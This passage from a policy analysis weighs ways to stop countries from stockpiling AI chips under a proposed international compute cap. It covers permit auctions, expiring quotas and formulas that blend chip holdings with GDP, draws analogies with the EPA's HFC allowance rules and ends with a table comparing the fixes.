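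How the revenue is spent could also restore the incentive to stockpile. Suppose a worldwide auction sold permits for $50,000 each and returned the money to countries in proportion to their chips. One more chip would then earn the country with 15% of the chips $42,500 in cash instead of quota. Christoph's proposal to spend the revenue in countries that lack computing power avoids this, though a country near the cutoff might then want to appear to have fewer chips.

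An auction would remove the incentive to add chips to get a larger quota, but parties could still add them beforehand for other reasons. More chips would strengthen a country's position if talks failed, and a company might want to finish a large training run before the cap applied.

The obvious opponents are current chip owners. At $50,000 a permit, American owners would have to pay $3.75 trillion to keep running 75 million chips that they can now run without paying for permits. Refrigerant companies made a similar objection on a smaller scale. Most who commented on auctions told EPA that auctions would raise prices and might leave existing businesses without allowances, and EPA did not propose an auction.

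Free allocation has opponents too. Carl Grolle, president of a refrigerant recycling company, complained in ACHR News' *HVACR Industry Responds to EPA's HFC Phasedown Rule* that EPA had given all the financial power to producers and importers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, a critic of the plan, objecting to "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning profits that exist because a government limits supply. Any binding cap would create such profits, and the choice between an auction and free permits determines who receives them.

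### Quotas that expire or change

Short-lived permits are worth less, so they give less reason to stockpile. If a permit brings in the same amount every year and buyers discount future income by 10% a year, the first five years account for 38% of its lifetime value. A five-year permit would therefore be worth about $19,000 instead of $50,000, and an extra chip would earn the country with 15% about $16,000. That country would buy surplus chips only if the chance of a quota were above 0.62.

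If the next quotas also depend on holdings, the updating problem described earlier appears at the next count. The expected gain is then

q × r × (C/W)(1 − s)

where q is the chance that the new baseline includes the purchase and r covers only the next period. A working cap would limit this second race, because nobody could hold more chips than permits. Parties might still buy permits from others just before the count.

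EPA rejected two ways of recalculating allowances because of such incentives. One would have based continued eligibility on a moving set of recent years, and EPA feared that companies would import small amounts just to stay eligible. The other would have shifted allowances to companies that used all of theirs, which could have encouraged them to import more than they needed. EPA still plans to review its method before 2029, when the cap falls from 60% of the baseline to 30%. Some companies had asked for a method that would last until 2036 so that they could plan.

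A chip treaty could instead set all its quota formulas at the start. For example, quotas could depend entirely on holdings in the first year, then shift in equal steps to GDP over ten years, without chips being counted again. An extra chip bought before the baseline date would again earn about $16,000, but there would be no second race to stockpile. The United States would keep its lead at first, which might make this plan easier to accept than an immediate mixed formula.

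### Comparing the fixes

Harrison and colleagues note that complex rules and frequent revisions tend to raise the cost of running an allocation system, so a fix that weakens the incentive to stockpile may also add paperwork. The table compares the fixes for a country with 15% of the world's chips. It assumes that the quota is certain to happen, that permits are worth $50,000 each, and that the cap equals the world's stock, which grew 2.6-fold in the last year. Buying a surplus chip is profitable if the remaining gain is above $10,000.

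| Fix | Remaining gain from one late chip | Data needed | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $42,500 | Holdings on one date | Countries with few chips |
| Backdated baseline | $0 if nobody moves the date | Past holdings | Countries that built recently |
| Standstill | $0 while it holds | Deliveries and installations | China, chipmakers |
| Weight of 0.24 for the last 12 months | $19,200 | Date each chip arrived | Countries that built recently |
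| Weight of 0.10 for the last 12 months | $9,500 | Date each chip arrived | Countries that built recently |
| Weight falling from 1 to 0 over 12 months | $66,000 on the first day, $0 on the last | Exact date each chip arrived | Countries that built recently |
| Average of three yearly counts | $27,700 | Holdings on three dates | Fast-growing countries |
| Half holdings, half GDP | $21,300 | Holdings and GDP | United States |
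| A quarter holdings, the rest GDP | $10,600 | Holdings and GDP | United States |
| Worldwide auction | $0 unless revenue follows holdings | Permits and chips in use | Existing chip owners |
| Five-year quotas, then a new count | $16,100, and a new reward at each count | A fresh count every five years | Companies with long-term plans |
| Ten-year shift from holdings to GDP | $16,400 | Holdings once, GDP every year | United States in later years |
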